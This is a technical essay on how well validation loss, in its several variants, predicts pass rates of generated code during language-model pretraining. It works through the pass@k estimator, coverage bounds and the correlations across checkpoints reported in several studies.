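# Validation Loss as a Predictor of Execution-Based Coding Performance During Pretraining

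## What the loss and the test results each measure

A language model for code learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During pretraining, the long first phase in which the model trains on billions of tokens of existing code and text, its developers need a way to tell whether it is improving. The measure that takes the least compute is validation loss, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to tokens in text outside its training data. But developers want to know whether the programs the model writes run and pass tests, which validation loss does not measure.

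In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point in training) every 5 billion tokens, which gave them twenty checkpoints and a loss curve that fell steadily. Whether the twentieth checkpoint writes better programs than the tenth, and whether the team could have known this from the curve alone, depends on which loss the curve shows and how the team scores the programs.

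### The loss and its units

For a text of N tokens t₁ … t_N, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat; with base 2 it is the bit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, read the same sum as a code length: a compressor built on the model needs one bit for a token to which the model gave probability 1/2, and four bits for a token at 1/16. Lower loss means a shorter file. Perplexity is the loss put back through the exponential, e^L, so a loss of 0.5 nats per token is a perplexity of about 1.65, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 1.65 equally likely tokens.

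Both numbers depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text. The Codex team at OpenAI, whose results come up below, added tokens for runs of spaces and so needed about 30% fewer tokens for the same code. The total loss on a file now spreads over fewer tokens, and the average per token shifts for that reason alone. Developers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore divide by the length of the text itself. Bits per byte (BPB) is

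BPB = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

with L in nats. Bits per character (BPC) has the number of characters in place of the number of bytes. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large open training corpus, prefers bytes, because Unicode leaves some doubt about what counts as one character. For source code the choice hardly matters, since most of it is plain ASCII at one byte per character.

A model with a loss of 0.5 nats per token and a tokenizer that averages 3.2 bytes per token has a BPB of 0.5 / (0.693 × 3.2), or about 0.225. A second model with a loss of 0.6 nats per token and 4.0 bytes per token is worse per token but slightly better in BPB, at about 0.216. Differences of this size in bytes per token are common. *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192.

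BPB is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although many papers say it is. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that spread probability evenly over their vocabulary. Such a model has a BPB of tokens per byte times log₂ of the vocabulary size. As the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises, but they do not cancel. On English web text, their product is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Some tokenizers therefore give a model a lower BPB before it has learned anything. This matters when comparing models from different laboratories, but not for the team with twenty checkpoints, because its tokenizer never changes.

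### Three losses under one name

Papers use "validation loss" for averages over quite different texts, and much apparent disagreement between them starts there.

Training loss is the average loss on the batches the model is currently learning from. Measuring it takes no extra computation because the training step already produces it. It behaves much like validation loss as long as every batch is new to the model, but once batches repeat, memorisation lowers it.

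Held-out corpus loss is a model's loss on code that developers set aside from the pretraining corpus or collected after it. Huang and colleagues collected 98 million characters, mostly Python, from GitHub between June and September 2023, using the newest code they could get to avoid overlap with the models' training data. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 files in each of twelve programming languages and removed repositories that also appear in The Pile. They could not remove overlap with Codex's training data because they did not know what it contained. The held-out text need not be mainly code. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) has 18,523 documents, drawn from The Stack, a collection of source code, as well as books, Reddit, Wikipedia and web pages. Much of a drop in loss on that mixture could come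 from better prediction of prose.

Reference-solution loss is the average on known solutions to benchmark problems, given the problem statement. If x is the statement and y₁ … y_M the tokens of the solution,

L_ref = −(1/M) Σ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

so the statement serves as context and its own tokens do not count. Xing and colleagues call this "valid-loss", and they track it beside the other two on all twenty checkpoints. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, use a close relative, the likelihood of "gold references", though on mathematics problems and not on code.

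The held-out corpus loss averages over all the kinds of text in a GitHub corpus, which, as the Codex team pointed out, include class definitions, configuration files, scripts and even files that only store data. The reference-solution loss covers only the kind of program that the benchmark asks for, but it scores just one way of solving each problem, and somebody has to supply that solution. Xing and colleagues treated the HumanEval problems as having no reference solutions, although the original Python problems do come with a function body. They had a larger model, CodeLlama-34B, write the solutions, then left out problems that they judged too complex for a model of one billion parameters. For the remaining problems, their loss partly measures how well the small model predicts the larger model's way of writing code.

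### Running the programs

To compute an execution-based score, an evaluator gives the model a problem, samples a program from it, runs the program and checks the result, without considering how probable the program was. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over problems.

The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs per problem and count the problems with at least one success. That estimate is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, instead draw a larger number n of programs, count the c that pass, and compute for each problem

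pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no passing program. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 selections, 56 of them without a success, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.2.

Chen and colleagues warn that estimating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate of 0.2, as 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67, is biased. The estimate is too low on average, and the bias matters most when n is not much larger than k. They used n = 200 for k up to 100.

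Five benchmarks recur in the evidence on loss and coding scores:

- HumanEval, also from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function signature, a description and on average 7.7 tests.
- MBPP, from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), has 974 short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve.
- DS-1000, which Lai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DS-1000*, built from StackOverflow questions, has a thousand data science problems across seven Python libraries.
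- BIRD-SQL asks for database queries in SQL and scores them by running them; Xing and colleagues used 1,533 of its questions.
- SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), has 500 real GitHub issues from Python repositories. The model must edit the repository so that tests for the fix pass and older tests keep passing.

Test results can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected working fixes, for instance because they required a function name that is not in the issue. Every frontier model in the study could also reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem statements from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting the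 benchmark. Memorisation is equally a problem for the reference-solution loss, since a model will assign a high probability to a solution it has seen.

### How to say that two measures agree

Studies that compare loss with pass rates mostly report one of two correlation coefficients, both of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's, the rank correlation, replaces each value with its rank and measures only how closely the two rankings match. The coefficients here have their signs reversed, so a positive value means that lower loss goes with higher scores.

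The choice between Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients matters when the relation between loss and pass rate is not linear. If five checkpoints have losses of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and pass rates of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 30 percent, the pass rate rises with every drop in loss, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 in absolute value, while Pearson's is only 0.84. A team needs this agreement in rank to pick the best checkpoint, but to forecast the pass rate it needs the curve relating pass rate to loss, which a rank correlation does not provide.

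BPB and pass@1 agreed only weakly when Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Across these models, BPB on the benchmark problems and their reference answers had a Pearson correlation with pass@1 of 0.22 on MBPP and 0.28 on HumanEval. Noise explains part of the weak correlation, because the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as from run to run.

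### Why developers want a stand-in

The first reason is that running tests takes far more computation and setup than measuring loss. At the sample count that the Codex team used, scoring twenty checkpoints on HumanEval requires generating and running 656,000 programs (20 × 164 × 200). Generated code is also unsafe to run on an ordinary machine, so the evaluator needs a sandbox that keeps it away from files and networks. Schaeffer and colleagues cut their two benchmarks to 128 problems each to reduce the computation. Such cuts are not enough for some uses. Xing and colleagues wanted to score individual training samples by their effect on coding ability, and estimated that this would require running billions of programs. Measuring the loss on reference solutions takes one pass over a few hundred short texts, with no sampling.

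Test scores stay close to zero for a long stretch, but the loss can still measure progress on problems that the model never solves. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), every one-billion-parameter model scored below 3% on both HumanEval and MBPP, even with 20 samples per problem. The paper's main results omit those scores and report the bits per byte (BPB) of the reference answers instead. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also measures HumanEval by the BPB of the reference answers for its small and medium-sized models.

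Pass/fail results are also coarse. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth about 0.6 percentage points. With one sample per problem and a true pass rate of 20%, the standard error is about 3 points, so checkpoints at 18% and 20% are practically indistinguishable. More samples per problem reduce the error, but not the part that comes from having only 164 problems.

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, the developers used the BPB of reference answers to evaluate small experiments, with up to about a billion parameters. They evaluated the final pretraining run and the stage after it with benchmarks that execute code. For these benchmarks, they dropped noisy tasks from the average and increased the number of samples until differences were clear.

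### The Codex results

The comparison between loss and executed code begins with Chen and colleagues. They took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, for 100 billion tokens. On a held-out split of that corpus the loss followed a power law in model size,

L = (N / 5.92 × 10⁷)^−0.13

where N is now the number of parameters outside the embedding layer. Ten times the parameters multiply the loss by about 0.74, and the formula puts a model with N of 12 billion near 0.50.

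Pass rates on HumanEval also rose with model size, but along a different curve. At the best sampling settings, they roughly followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of the number of parameters, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and necessarily flattening as they approach 100%.

| Codex model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12M | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85M | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300M | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 2.5B | 21.4% | 59.5% |
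| 12B | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The larger model had both the lower loss and the higher pass rate. Chen and colleagues plotted loss and pass rate separately against model size, but not against each other, and their models shared data, tokenizer and training method. Size could therefore explain both trends, which weakens the evidence that loss itself predicts pass rate. They left open whether loss still tracks the pass rate when something other than size changes, or from one checkpoint to the next. Two models with equal loss may well differ in pass rate.

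The same paper shows why measures that rely on a reference text need caution. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. Chen and colleagues computed it for their largest model's HumanEval samples and plotted the scores of passing and failing programs separately for four problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so similarity to the reference did not reliably indicate whether a program passed. The result does not carry over directly to the reference-solution loss, because BLEU compares finished texts while the loss uses the model's probabilities, but both depend on a single written answer.

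Pass rates also depend on how the evaluator samples. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the model's probabilities when low and flattens them when high. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred attempts help only if they differ. The loss involves no sampling, so these settings don't affect it. A pass rate therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings, which vary between studies. Xu and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, while Schaeffer and colleagues used only 1.0.

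## How token probabilities turn into passing programs

When a model samples at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, it draws each token with the same probability used to compute its loss. The loss and the pass rate then both depend on these probabilities, and a few lines of algebra relate the two.

### The probability of one program

Take a known solution y of M tokens to a problem x. Its reference-solution loss times M is the summed loss S. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the model writes exactly this solution with probability

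p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_M | x, y₁, …, y_M₋₁) = e^(−S)

This step is exact. It doesn't assume that tokens are independent, because each factor already takes the earlier tokens into account.

Because S is a sum over tokens, the effect of a drop in loss depends heavily on the solution's length. For a solution of 100 tokens, a loss of 0.05 nats per token gives S = 5, and the model writes that solution in 0.7% of its attempts. At 0.03 nats per token, S = 3 and the model writes it in 5% of attempts. This drop of 0.02 nats, barely visible on most loss curves, makes the solution about seven times as likely. The same drop makes a 20-token solution only 1.5 times as likely. It makes a 300-token solution about 400 times as likely, but the probability rises only from 0.00003% to 0.01%, which is still too low to show up in an ordinary benchmark run.

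*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this effect to explain why some skills seem absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones. If the loss falls smoothly with model size but the score requires every token of an answer to be right, accuracy is roughly the per-token probability raised to the power of the answer's length, which rises sharply as models grow. On arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 family's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew from one digit to five. With enough test problems, even the small models scored above chance. The formula assumes that tokens are independent and equally likely to be right, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. It still explains how pass rates can stay near zero while the loss improves steadily.

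### From one program to pass@k

The probability of passing with one sample is the total probability of all programs that pass:

p = Σ p(y | x), over every y that passes the tests

The chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is exact when p is the true success probability rather than an observed success rate.

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging over problems. The Codex paper (Chen et al.) shows three HumanEval problems that its largest model solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, the model almost certainly solves the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so the average pass@100 is 80%. Averaging the three probabilities first and putting the result, 0.36, into the formula would give a pass@100 of practically 100%.

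The loss also averages over problems, but it averages the logarithms of probabilities. Suppose, for example, that only the reference solution passes and that all solutions have the same length. Model A has a summed loss of 4 on every problem. Model B has a summed loss of 1 on half of the problems and 7 on the other half. Their mean losses are equal, so the two models would look the same on a loss curve.

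| Samples per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 17% | 50% |
| 50 | 60% | 52% |
| 100 | 84% | 54% |

With one sample per problem, model B's expected pass rate is ten times model A's, because B has a 37% (e^(−1)) chance of solving half of the problems. With a hundred samples, B is practically certain to solve those problems, but it solves only 9% of the ones where the summed loss is 7. Model A's 1.8% chance per sample is enough to solve most problems in a hundred attempts. A overtakes B at 40 samples.

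Mean summed loss determines the geometric mean of the reference probabilities, which is e^(−4) for both models, while pass@1 is the arithmetic mean of those probabilities. The arithmetic mean can't be lower than the geometric mean, so a mean summed loss of 4 guarantees a pass@1 of at least 1.8%. It puts almost no upper limit on pass@1, since a model with a summed loss of 400 on one problem in a hundred and zero on the rest also averages 4 and has a pass@1 of 99%.

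*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports such a reversal in a trained model. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open base model, to output only the final answer on 12,000 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, and tested it on 500 others. Between the first and fourth pass over the training problems, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model put increasing probability on its top answer to each problem. Only a small share of these answers were correct, and on the other problems further samples mostly repeated the mistake. The experiment tested fine-tuning on mathematics, not pretraining or coding. It shows that the ranking of checkpoints can depend on k, but not that this can happen while validation loss is falling, because four passes over the same problems may have raised the loss on unseen ones.

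Chen, Raventós and colleagues describe minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set. This is true for a single problem with a single correct answer, because both measures depend only on p, but it fails across several problems, as in the example of models A and B.

A loss that matches pass@N would be −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N) for each problem. Its gradient is the gradient of the ordinary loss −ln p multiplied by

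w = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a weight for pass@N that equals 1 when N is 1, which recovers standard cross-entropy. For N = 100, the formula above gives a weight of 0.96 to a problem with a summed loss of 7 and almost none to a problem with a summed loss of 1, since a hundred samples will solve the second problem anyway. Ordinary pretraining has no such weight, so it keeps lowering the loss on both problems, and the average loss falls by the same amount whether or not the pass rate improves at any sampling budget.

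### Many correct programs, few decisive tokens

The assumption that only the reference passes is badly wrong for code, because many different programs can do the same thing as the reference. Chen and colleagues chose to run programs partly for this reason. One of their HumanEval problems asks for a list with every element increased by one. The reference is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, but a loop would also pass, as would the same line with a different variable name.

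Suppose a model always writes this line correctly but picks the variable name uniformly from 20 options. Its pass@1 is 100%, but it writes the exact reference only 5% of the time, and the reference-solution loss includes ln 20, or 3.0 nats, for a choice that doesn't affect the test results. The probability of the reference is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of passing, because the loss on one solution doesn't measure the probability of other correct programs.

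Which tokens account for a drop in loss matters as much as the size of the drop. Most tokens in a program are layout, names and syntax, while a few decide whether it works. Another HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions. Its solution checks that the position's remainder when divided by 2 is 0 and the element's is 1. If a model swaps those two digits, every other token is still correct, but the program fails because it sums the even elements in odd positions.

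Suppose two models are scored on the same 100-token solution. Model C has a summed loss of 3.0 on names and layout and 0.1 on the decisive tokens, while model D has 1.0 and 2.0. D has the lower total loss, 3.0 against 3.1. But if the choice of names and layout affects neither the program's correctness nor the odds on the decisive tokens, C passes with probability e^(−0.1), about 90%, and D with probability e^(−2), about 14%. In a corpus of ordinary source files, much of the remaining loss comes from comments, names and string constants, so a change in average loss could come mostly from tokens that don't affect whether a program passes.

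*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction to argue that the reliability of long outputs depends on a few decision points rather than on uniform accuracy per token. With five such points at 99% accuracy each, the chance of success is 95% regardless of length. The more pessimistic argument it disputes assumes that every token has an independent chance e of being wrong, so a text of n tokens is flawless with probability (1 − e)^n, or 0.7% for a 1% error rate and 500 tokens. The paper also argues that errors on the consequential tokens tend to differ between samples, which would explain why a majority vote over several answers recovers so much accuracy. If the same were true of code, it would favour repeated sampling. But the paper's examples come from long-context retrieval and reasoning benchmarks, and the number of decision points in a large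 program presumably grows with its length.

A model's own probabilities are a limited guide to which of its programs for a problem are correct. Chen and colleagues sampled many programs per problem and submitted only one. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token did better than choosing at random. Choosing the one with the highest log-probability for the whole program, summed over its tokens, could do slightly worse than random, perhaps because a sum favours short programs. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one random sample. Choosing from 100 samples by average log-probability raised this to 44.5%, and choosing by running the tests raised it to 77.5%, so average log-probability gave about a sixth of the improvement that the tests did.

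### Choosing an option and writing a program

Many of the benchmarks that developers compare with loss don't require the model to generate text. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the item as correct if the right option has the highest probability. The score therefore depends only on the options' relative likelihoods. An option with a probability of one in a million is still chosen if the others each have one in ten million, and overfitting can lower the likelihood of every option without changing the score.

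A model that writes a program has no list of candidates to choose from and must produce every token itself. Its chance of passing therefore depends on the absolute probability it assigns to correct programs, which tends to fall as programs get longer. The model also has to continue from its own output, whereas the reference-solution loss scores each token given the reference's own preceding tokens. Once a generated program departs from the reference, say by opening a loop where the reference calls a library function, the reference loss doesn't measure what the model writes next. The model may complete a different correct program, or it may misuse the loop variable three lines later.

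Evidence on multiple-choice tests doesn't support the simple claim that loss suits classification better than generation, though this contrast might suggest it. Xing and colleagues note that earlier work on the influence of training data mostly scored classification tasks by accuracy, while most coding tasks are generative. They took this difference as a reason to use the loss for code.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how strongly each item's scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option, but only about 40% did after they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed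 to one. Turning those probabilities into right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further. This happens because the rescaled and right-or-wrong scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which varied by orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct one. For example, if the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other 0.6 is spread evenly, and incorrectly when a single wrong option has all of it.

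When a model samples a program, pass@1 depends only on the total probability of the correct programs, not on how the model divides the rest among wrong ones. In this respect, sampling is closer to the loss than multiple choice is. The division matters again under greedy decoding, where the evaluator takes the most probable token at every step, because a correct token is chosen only if it is more probable than every wrong token in the vocabulary.

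*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that multiple-choice accuracy can also stay at chance until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, as it did on the knowledge tests MMLU and C-Eval. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had earlier found that abrupt gains disappear under a continuous measure such as the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. In the 2024 study, the Brier score did improve before the loss reached the threshold, but it was still no better than that of random guessing. Smooth improvement while the loss is above the threshold therefore need not mean that the model has begun to answer the questions.

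The relation looks much cleaner when averaged over tasks. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, mean accuracy on five language tasks fell on a single curve against validation BPB, across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. The BPB of reference answers on HumanEval and two other benchmarks also fell on a single curve. But this second curve relates one loss to another, without any programs being run, so it can't show whether pass rates would follow the same curve. The study therefore offers no comparison between classification and executed code.

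Multiple-choice scores can start to improve earlier in training than pass rates on 100-token programs, because the probability of a correct sequence falls exponentially with its length and an answer option is only a few tokens long. But multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of specific wrong answers, which loss on correct text doesn't measure.

### Coverage instead of average loss

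Models A and B differed in how their loss was distributed over problems, which an average can't show. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average with a measure of the tail. Let π be the distribution of responses in the data and π̂ the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where the prompt x and the response y come from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the data does. Despite the name, a low value is good.

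Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the best one according to some check. When the check is a test suite, the success rate is pass@N. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. The training data must also contain good responses to the task. If the data gives a correct response 10% of the time, the bound on the model's error multiplies its coverage failures by ten.

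The summed validation loss is, on average, the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the mean of the log ratio ln(π/π̂) over whole responses in the data. The entropy does not depend on the model, so loss and KL divergence rank models the same way on the same text. Cov_N is the probability that the log ratio exceeds ln N.

A bound connects them. Write r for π/π̂. Since r averages 1 under the model, KL equals the model's average of r ln r − r + 1, which is never negative. Wherever r is at least N, that expression is at least r × (ln N − 1 + 1/N), and the model's average of r over those cases is exactly Cov_N. Dropping the small term 1/N gives

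Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e), for N > e

With a KL of 2 nats, the bound limits Cov_N to at most 55% for N = 100 and 24% for N = 10,000. To guarantee a Cov_N of at most 10%, N has to exceed a billion. The bound is nearly tight for a worst-case pair of distributions but looser for most pairs.

The reference is the only response in the data for the models in the table, so the ratio is 1/p, or e^S. Both models have a KL of 4. At N = 10 the threshold is 2.3 nats, so Cov_N is 100% for model A and 50% for model B. At N = 100 the threshold is 4.6 nats, so Cov_N is 0% for model A and still 50% for model B. The coverage profile reproduces the reversal between the two models, which mean loss does not show.

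### Why length affects KL more than coverage

The KL for a whole response is the sum of the KL contributed by each token. A model with a KL of 0.02 nats per token relative to the data therefore has a KL of 2 nats on responses of 100 tokens and 20 nats on responses of 1,000. At 20 nats, the bound stays above 100%, and so rules nothing out, until N passes a billion. Chen, Huang and colleagues also construct a simple family of models in which any learner with n training examples can end up with a KL of at least H/4n, where H is the response length.

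Coverage need not grow with response length as KL does, because it counts each failure once, however bad the failure is. Suppose that on 1% of responses the model's log-probability is lower than the data distribution's by 1 nat per token, and that the two match on the rest. These responses add 1 nat to KL if they are 100 tokens long and 10 nats if they are 1,000 tokens long. At N = 100, Cov_N is 1% in both cases. KL can even be infinite while coverage failures remain rare. If a coin rarely lands heads and the training sample contains no heads, the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. Its KL is then infinite, but it fails to cover only the rare tosses that land heads.

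The paper's main theorem generalises this by bounding the coverage of the model that best fits its training data. The bound does not depend explicitly on response length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. For one class of simplified language models, the bound depends instead on a measure of how many tokens are "pivotal", meaning that they vary a great deal given what came before. If nearly every token were pivotal, the bound would lose its advantage over one that depends on length. Coverage can still worsen with length under plain stochastic gradient descent, but the paper proves that normalising the gradients removes this dependence. The paper speculates that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, has a similar benefit.

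To test the idea, Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs rather than write code. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes and four valid paths from start to goal, but the data always used one of them. A parity rule determined that path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied required a computation over half of the nodes, which was too hard for the models to learn at that stage. They were first pretrained on an even mixture of these two kinds of graph and a third kind, then fine-tuned on the 90/10 mixture. During fine-tuning, KL kept falling, while coverage improved and then worsened. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did.

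A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose the model has narrowed the answer for each graph to the two candidate paths but can't tell which rule applies. If it splits its probability evenly, its loss is 0.69 nats and ten samples contain the right path 99.9% of the time. If it moves to a 90/10 split favoring the more common rule, the loss falls to 0.33 and pass@1 rises from 50% to 82%. But pass@10 drops to 96.5%, because each sample now has only a 10% chance of being right on the rarer kind of graph, and Cov₅ rises from zero to 10%. The analogue in code would be a corpus with a dominant idiom and a rare one that certain problems need, though the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

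A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24 and included a small share of graphs that were too hard to learn. KL at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not change with it.

### Selecting a checkpoint by tournament

Nobody can compute Cov_N on real code, since the probabilities under the data distribution are unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints with one another. For each pair, they measure the share of validation responses to which the other checkpoint assigns at least N times the candidate's probability. A candidate's score is its largest share across all these comparisons, and they select the checkpoint with the lowest score.

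The tournament takes one pass over the validation responses per checkpoint, as ordinary validation does, plus some arithmetic on the summed log-probabilities, and it doesn't require running any programs. In the graph experiment, it selected checkpoints with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL. Its guarantee is relative to the candidates, though. With only models A and B in the pool, it ends in a tie, because each gives the reference about 20 times the probability the other does on half of the problems. A second version has a stronger guarantee for small N but requires sampling from the models.

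Reference solutions cause the same problem for coverage, because it depends on the probability of texts. A model that writes correct programs in an unusual style can have poor coverage and a high pass rate. The paper makes the general point that when only the final answer matters, coverage of answers is enough, and it can be much better than coverage of whole responses. For programs, the answer would be the program's behaviour, so measuring this coverage would still require running the program.

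### Low perplexity on a wrong answer

A single wrong answer can also have almost no loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the task of copying a string of bits, with a theorem that covers transformers with commonly used position encodings. Suppose such a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, with each bit's probability safely above one half. Then for every sufficiently long prefix, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly with nearly the same log-perplexity. If the model is certain about the first string, the log-perplexity of the wrong copy tends to zero as the length grows.

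The proof flips one bit of the input. An earlier continuity result implies that changing a vanishing share of the input hardly alters the model's output probabilities, so when given the altered string, the model still writes the original and gets one bit wrong. The penalty for that bit is finite because implementations keep probabilities above some small floor. With a floor of one in a million, the penalty is at most 13.8 nats, which adds at most 0.0014 nats per bit when averaged over 10,000 bits. Experiments on a small purpose-built transformer and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, fit this account. For both models, the log-perplexities of a string of zeros and of the same string ending in a 1 grew closer as the strings got longer, while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed.

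The theorem establishes less about validation loss than the obvious parallel with a program that has one wrong index suggests. It proves that a bad input exists but doesn't estimate how common such inputs are in real code. It scores each bit after the model's own greedy output, whereas validation loss scores each token after the true text. It also compares two inputs under one model, while a developer choosing a checkpoint compares two models on the same large collection of inputs. One of those models may well have the lower average loss because it makes fewer such mistakes.

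The paper's other argument does compare models. Suppose a classifier with two classes always gives its chosen answer the same confidence c and is right with frequency a. Its loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence has a loss of 0.61. One with 80% accuracy and 95% confidence has a loss of 0.64, so selecting by loss would reject the more accurate model. At 95% confidence, it would need 81% accuracy to match the first model's loss. Veličković and colleagues use the term iso-perplexity curves for the lines along which different combinations of accuracy and confidence give the same loss. Higher confidence can also offset lower accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.55, and it could drop to 77% accuracy and still improve its loss by raising its confidence to 80%.

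Real models don't have uniform confidence, so Veličković and colleagues also followed checkpoints of one transformer on the parity task, which asks whether a bit string contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved it every 100 steps. On held-out strings from the same range, lower loss went with higher scores (the Pearson correlation between negated loss and score was 0.94). On strings of 128 bits the relation reversed, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. For a code model, this means that loss on short functions like those in the corpus is a poor basis for ranking checkpoints that will have to write much longer programs.

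## Loss and pass rate within a single training run

The Codex models differed in size, which could explain the differences in both their losses and their pass rates. Xing and colleagues compared twenty checkpoints of one model trained on data from a single source, so only the amount of training varied. This makes their comparison a closer test of whether loss tracks the pass rate.

### Twenty checkpoints and seven tasks

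Their model follows the architecture of CodeLlama, an open code model from Meta. They trained it from random weights on 100 billion tokens sampled at random from the 260 billion in StarCoderData, a public collection of source code. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, stayed at 0.0001 for most of the run.

At every checkpoint they measured three losses and the scores on seven tasks. The tasks were HumanEval in three languages (Python, Java and C++), MBPP, DS-1000, BIRD-SQL and CrossCodeEval, a set of 2,665 Python completions that depend on code in other files. To measure the reference-solution loss, they built a validation set for each task from the benchmark's own problems. They drew 200 at random from each of the four larger benchmarks and used all of HumanEval except the problems they had dropped as too complex.

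The table gives the rank correlation of each loss with each score over the twenty checkpoints.

| Task | Reference-solution loss | Training loss | Held-out corpus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| HumanEval, Java | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| HumanEval, C++ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| MBPP | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| DS-1000 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| BIRD-SQL | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
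| CrossCodeEval | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that the reference-solution loss is an efficient and reliable alternative to running the benchmarks. Some details of the set-up make their case weaker than the first column suggests.

CrossCodeEval has the highest coefficient before rounding, but it is scored by exact match with a reference completion, not by running code. At a temperature of 1, the chance of an exact match is the probability the model assigns to the reference, so this score is close to a second measurement of the same loss. The six execution-based tasks have coefficients from 0.74 to 0.96.

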